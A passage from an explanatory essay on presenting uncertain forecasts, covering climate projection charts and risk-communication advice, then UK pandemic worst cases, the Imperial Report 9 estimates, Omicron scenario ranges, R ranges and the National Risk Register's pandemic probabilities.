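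A participant who knew of disputes about the models could reasonably give them less than full weight and keep some of their own view. However, more than 100 MBA students, who had prepared for a simulated climate negotiation, began with probabilities similar to the policymakers' and moved further towards the forecast. The students were also less confident in their first answers. Only 18% of the policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers had to rescale the other policymakers' answers.

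Policymakers who saw a dot for every model were more likely to move their answers towards the forecast, except for warming above 4°C. They didn't find this chart more credible than the others, and the format made no difference to the students. A possible explanation is that a box alone doesn't show where the projections cluster, so people rely on what they already believe, as the readers of bare ranges described earlier did. The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody asked the participants how they thought the projections were spread within the box.

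### Advice from 17 reviews

Craig, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, looked for advice on presenting such forecasts in 17 earlier reviews of research on communicating risk. Their recommendations are:

- Explain probabilities and statistics even to specialists, because scientists misread them too.
- Give numbers, possibly with words beside them.
- Keep the same denominator when comparing risks. Next to a risk of 1 in 10, for example, write 1 in 5 as "2 in 10".
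- Consider icon arrays, which are grids of small symbols with some coloured in to show how many people or cases a risk affects.
- Work with the people who will use the information, and give it to them gradually.

One of the 17 reviews, on weather forecasts, is relevant to the dots in Paris. It found that showing individual model runs made people more aware of what could happen, but could also distract them from the most likely outcome. It also found that people often misunderstood confidence intervals, though forecasts with probabilities still improved understanding compared with forecasts of a single outcome.

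Twelve of the 17 reviews were about health, and most of the research came from North America and Europe. The reviews had hardly covered the formats climate scientists mainly use: box plots, maps and plume charts, which show many projections fanning out over time. Craig and colleagues looked only at whether people understood the information, not at what they decided.

An icon array would have made the argument over the 2013 range easier to follow. Suppose the IPCC had shown 100 possible worlds and had agreed with Freeman and colleagues about the numbers. In 2007, 17 worlds would have had a sensitivity below 2°C, 66 would have been at 3°C, and 17 would have been above 4.5°C. In 2013, 27 would have been below 2°C, 56 at 3.3°C, and 17 above 4.5°C. Readers could have seen that mild outcomes had become more common and that the middle value had risen, and asked the IPCC what evidence justified the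 higher value.

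## Ranges and worst cases in pandemic forecasts

In an epidemic, ministers may have to act on a range within days, whereas climate scientists have had four decades to revise theirs. In 2009, 2020 and 2021, British scientists published possible death tolls that applied only under stated conditions, which readers often lost track of. The figures weren't probabilities, so none of them was a credal interval.

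### Swine flu and the 65,000 deaths

Laboratories confirmed the UK's first cases of swine flu, a new strain of influenza, on 27 April 2009. Two months later the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers in a crisis, urgently asked its modellers for figures that emergency planners could use. The government released them on 16 July, with a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths, and revised them in September and October.

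*The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review for the UK's health ministers, found that people came to believe the government was "predicting" 65,000 deaths, which was its worst case. They believed this even though England's chief medical officer had taken great care to tell journalists that the figures were for planning, and Hine thought the vast majority of the reporting was highly responsible. By 18 March 2010, the known death toll was 457, about 0.7% of the worst case.

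That gap alone doesn't discredit the worst case, since most severe scenarios never happen. Hine's more serious criticism was that the modellers had chosen a reasonable worst case for each factor, such as the share of people who fall ill and the share of those who die, and then combined them into a much less likely scenario.

Suppose assessors give each factor a value that has a 5% chance of being too low. If there are n independent factors, all lognormal and equally uncertain, the chance that the true total exceeds the combined figure is

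$$1-\Phi\!\left(1.645\sqrt{n}\right)$$

This probability is 5% with one factor, 1% with two, and about 0.01% with five. Some of the people Hine interviewed called the likelihood of such scenarios vanishingly small, which is an exaggeration for two factors but fair for many.

In a new epidemic, a higher estimate of one factor may also mean a lower estimate of another. Many people with swine flu had no symptoms, so nobody knew how many had caught it. If 50 people die among 10,000 known cases, the fatality rate seems to be 0.5%. If there were really 100,000 cases, the virus has spread more widely than the known cases suggest, but the fatality rate is only 0.05%. An assessor who combines the wider spread with the 0.5% rate overestimates the deaths, because that rate leaves out the undetected cases.

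According to Hine, the modellers had enough data after the first wave to forecast the second very accurately. But the government never used those forecasts in public, because it was still concentrating on the planning figures. The public therefore had a worst case but no best estimate. Hine recommended publishing forecasts at regular intervals, so that no single figure would be big news and the changes between them would show how uncertain the science was.

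Hine also noticed that officials who lack information tend to assume the worst and spend accordingly. The alternative is to act on the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course if necessary. Hine wanted ministers to choose between the two deliberately. Flexible contracts make the choice easier. The government could buy between 30 million and 132 million doses of vaccine, and the larger number was enough for two doses per person. One dose turned out to be sufficient. Baxter had agreed to a break clause in its contract, but GSK, the other supplier, had not.

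### The same worst case, with more people

Hine asked the government to reconsider the phrase "reasonable worst case" because it makes the outcome sound fairly likely. A year later, the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011) still used it. Planners were to prepare for up to 50% of the population having symptoms and up to 2.5% of those people dying. In a risk assessment released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials admitted that combining these figures "can be misleading" and that both rates were relatively unlikely to be high together, but they kept the resulting 750,000 deaths as the national planning figure.

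According to the UK government's pandemic strategy, the worst case in the 2025 National Risk Register was 840,000 deaths. If half of 67 million people fall ill and 2.5% of them die, there are about 840,000 deaths. The earlier figure of 750,000 uses the same percentages with a population of 60 million. A reader might think the increase of 90,000 meant that the threat had grown, but it came only from population growth.

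The worst cases also assume different responses. The 840,000 deaths are for a pandemic that nobody does anything to slow. UKHSA's separate worst case for a new coronavirus has 100,000 deaths in the first year, but it assumes that the government restricts contact and that people start getting an effective vaccine after about three months. The difference between the two figures therefore reflects the responses as well as the viruses. COVID-19 killed about 51,000 people in the UK in its first six months, which is about the same rate as in UKHSA's worst plausible coronavirus pandemic.

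### Half a million deaths if nobody acts

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. They estimated that if Britain did nothing about COVID-19 and each infected person passed the virus to 2.4 others at the start, 81% of people would catch it and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain (summarised in Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, *Impact assessment of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality*, 2020).

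The assumption about the virus made little difference to the total, which rose to 550,000 deaths with 2.6 new infections per person instead of 2.4. The government's response made far more difference. In the same table, Ferguson and colleagues put deaths at between 12,000 and 120,000 for the higher infection rate if the government imposed strict measures, depending on which combination it chose and how early it acted. A single range of "12,000 to 550,000 deaths" would have covered all of these results, but it would have presented the government's choice as uncertainty about the virus.

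On its web page for the report, the government wrote that the modelling had informed policy in recent weeks and was "the best assessment of the evidence at the time of writing". England went into lockdown a week after publication. The UK's chief scientific adviser had said in mid-March that 20,000 deaths would be a "good outcome". Pulse's *Lockdown stopped 470k Covid-19 deaths in UK, say researchers* reported that the toll had passed 40,000 by June, double the adviser's figure and less than a tenth of the 510,000. The response therefore went worse than the adviser had hoped, but the toll is little evidence about the model's accuracy, because the 510,000 was for a country that did nothing.

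According to NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), Imperial researchers later calculated that without the measures 3.2 million people in 11 European countries would have died by 4 May, and that lockdown had saved 470,000 lives in the UK. These estimates don't confirm the forecast of 510,000 deaths, since nobody observed a Britain without measures. Both figures also depend on what people would have done on their own. Many would have stayed at home as the hospitals filled, which would have lowered the toll, although overwhelmed hospitals could have raised it.

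A separate model gives some support. Its median forecast was 350,000 UK deaths by December 2021 without measures and 50,000 under the strictest lockdown, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*. The two models' forecasts without measures differ by about 160,000 deaths, but a minister would have acted on either.

The modellers also had to show that other people could reproduce their results. In *CovidSim Report 9*, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon released the files needed to recreate the report's tables, with a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which an outsider reruns a study's code. The certificate is evidence that the program produces the published numbers, but not that the assumptions were right.

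### Omicron

In December 2021, infections with Omicron, a new variant of the virus, were doubling about every two days in England. SPI-M-O, the group of modellers that reported to SAGE, considered scenarios from two universities. Its *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021) summarised the peaks under the restrictions already in force, called Plan B, and under two stricter sets that England had used while leaving lockdown earlier that year.

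| Restrictions | Peak infections a day | Peak hospital admissions a day | Peak deaths a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B | 600,000–2 million | 3,000–10,000 | 600–6,000 |
| Stricter ("Step 2") | 400,000–1.5 million | 3,000–7,000 | 500–3,000 |
| Strictest ("Step 1") | 200,000–1 million | 1,500–5,000 | 200–2,000 |

SPI-M-O wrote that these were "not forecasts or predictions". The groups had made different assumptions about how fast Omicron spread, how severe it was and how well vaccines worked, and SPI-M-O had merged their results into overall ranges that didn't belong to any one scenario. The lowest figures for deaths and admissions give one death for every five admissions, and the highest give three for every five, but neither pair describes an epidemic that any group had modelled.

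The ranges for deaths also overlap, but most of their width came from uncertainty about the virus, which would be the same under any rules. The overlap therefore doesn't show that stricter rules might make no difference. Comparing the lower ends suggests that the strictest rules would prevent 400 deaths a day at the peak, and comparing the upper ends suggests 4,000. Ministers needed the difference for each set of assumptions, which can't be worked out from merged ranges.

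SPI-M-O stressed the bottom of the range for admissions, writing that the Plan B scenarios generally had a minimum peak of 3,000 a day. *SAGE 99 Minute* (2021) said that modelling "indicates" a peak of "at least 3,000", and noted many uncertainties. The lowest result among a set of scenarios had started to sound like the lowest possible result. Critics looked at deaths instead. *Beware the modellers bearing bad news* (2021), a comment piece in the online magazine spiked, quoted both ends of the range for deaths and called it "huge".

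An obvious objection was that Omicron might be mild. SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021) reported that even if Omicron were only 20% as severe as Delta, the previous variant, one university's model still gave 3,000 to 9,000 admissions a day at the peak. Three days later, SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 22 December 2021* (2021) said that severity was still extremely difficult to estimate precisely.

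Waiting for strong evidence on severity would have meant waiting until after the wave had peaked. SPI-M-O expected that evidence to take four to six weeks, and England already had hundreds of thousands of new infections a day. Starting from 200,000, five more doublings would take only ten days and would bring the total to 6.4 million a day, which couldn't last. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with expert comment, argued for tighter restrictions on the same grounds, saying that good news would probably come too late to be of use if the plausible bad outcomes were the true ones.

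The government didn't go beyond Plan B, and daily deaths in England stayed below 600. In a statement written during the wave and later released by the Covid inquiry, SPI-M-O (2025) reported that care homes could expect more deaths, but on a smaller scale than before. It attributed this to a milder variant and effective vaccines.

The modellers could fairly say that they had never predicted 600 deaths a day. They had also warned that voluntary changes in behaviour could make a big difference, and thought such changes had probably kept admissions at 500 to 1,000 a day since July. But their scenarios assumed that people would change their behaviour no more than they had under similar rules before. A planner who treated the bottom of the range as the best case was therefore overlooking the possibility of a mild virus combined with a cautious public.

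SPI-M-O did give probabilities for other claims. It said admissions were "highly likely" (80 to 90% on its scale) to reach 1,000 to 2,000 a day by the end of the year. It gave none for the ranges of deaths, so readers had to supply their own, and the shopping mall experiment suggests that some would have settled on 6,000.

### When a range for R includes 1

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. For much of the pandemic the UK government published R as a range, and whether that range included 1 mattered more than its width.

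In June and July 2021, SPI-M-O put R for England at about 1.2 to 1.4, with infections growing by 3 to 6% a day. Together these imply about six days between one infection and the next, so daily infections after t days are

$$I_t=I_0\,R^{\,t/6}$$

| R | Daily infections now | After 30 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 3,300 | 1,100 |
| 0.95 | 10,000 | 7,700 | 6,000 |
| 1.1 | 10,000 | 16,100 | 25,900 |
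| 1.2 | 10,000 | 24,900 | 61,900 |
| 1.4 | 10,000 | 53,800 | 289,000 |

If R is between 1.2 and 1.4, the epidemic is growing, and a government that wants it to shrink has to act. Suppose instead that the range is 0.8 to 1.1, which is only slightly wider. If R is 0.8, people could increase their contacts by a quarter before infections started to rise. If it is 1.1, they need to cut their contacts by about 9% to stop infections from rising. Whether there is reason to relax the rules or tighten them therefore depends on where R falls in the range.

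At the midpoint, 0.95, infections would fall to 6,000 a day after 60 days. But if 0.8 and 1.1 are equally likely, the average of the two outcomes is about 13,500 a day, because an R of 1.1 adds more infections than an R of 0.8 removes. The probability that R is above 1 might be a more useful summary. If 0.8 to 1.1 is a 90% range and the uncertainty follows a bell curve, that probability is about 29%.

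Forecasters can check an estimate of R within weeks by counting cases, though the estimate may be out of date by then. In summer 2021, cases were rising but suddenly began to fall when many people isolated after contact with a case and others became more careful. The range of 1.2 to 1.4 for R described how the virus was spreading at the time and didn't predict how people would react.

### The chance of another pandemic

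The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, gives a 5–25% chance of a pandemic over five years. If the risk is constant, this is equivalent to 1.0–5.6% a year, or a 23–76% chance of at least one such pandemic over 25 years.

The historical record does little to narrow the uncertainty. If flu pandemics occur at random and there have been four in a century, a 90% range for the underlying rate is about 1.4 to 9.2 per century. That gives a probability of 7 to 37% for at least one in five years. The record helps even less with the reasonable worst case. Of the flu pandemics since 1918, only the first had a fatality rate near the planners' 2.5%. One event in about a century is consistent with a probability of 0.3 to 21% over five years, which overlaps three of the register's five bands. The assessors must have relied on judgement as well, and the government cites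 evidence that pandemics have become more likely over the past century.

The band's label adds to the confusion. In its guide to the register, the UK government describes 5–25% as a "High" likelihood, but on the yardstick that intelligence analysts use, which SPI-M-O attached to its Omicron statements, 10 to 20% is "highly unlikely". Both terms could therefore apply to a 15% chance of a pandemic. UKHSA's analysts use that yardstick where appropriate to turn their judgements into scores on the register's scale.

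Journalists reported different probabilities of a pandemic when UKHSA published its assessment in June 2026. Pulse's *Novel flu and coronavirus infections remain greatest health security threats*, written for doctors, gave a flu or coronavirus pandemic a 5–25% chance. Le Net (2026), in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, put it above 25%. Pulse's range fits the register and includes the 18% that the record implies for a flu pandemic of any severity. Both articles gave their figure as the chance of a pandemic, not of the reasonable worst case.

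UKHSA declined to score "Disease X", a pandemic from an as yet unidentified pathogen, because it didn't consider its method appropriate for an entirely hypothetical threat. A month later, the register included a score for such a pandemic. UKHSA expects Disease X to resemble one of its other scenarios, so hospitals could prepare for those without a separate number. The register's band is more useful to a finance minister comparing pandemics with floods and power cuts.

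How useful the range is depends on the price of the precaution. UKHSA puts the economic cost of its flu scenario at £1.9 trillion. Multiplying that by the ends of the register's 5–25% band gives an expected loss of £95 billion to £475 billion over five years. The government has promised £1 billion for pandemic readiness over the same period. Even at the bottom of the band, that spending would pay for itself if it cut the cost of a pandemic by about 1%, so the range is precise enough for a decision like this.

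A £20 billion programme that cut the damage by a tenth would be harder to judge. It would save £190 billion in a pandemic, so it is worth buying only if the probability is above about 10.5%. A planner who knows only the band can't tell whether to buy it and would have to ask the assessors for their best estimate.
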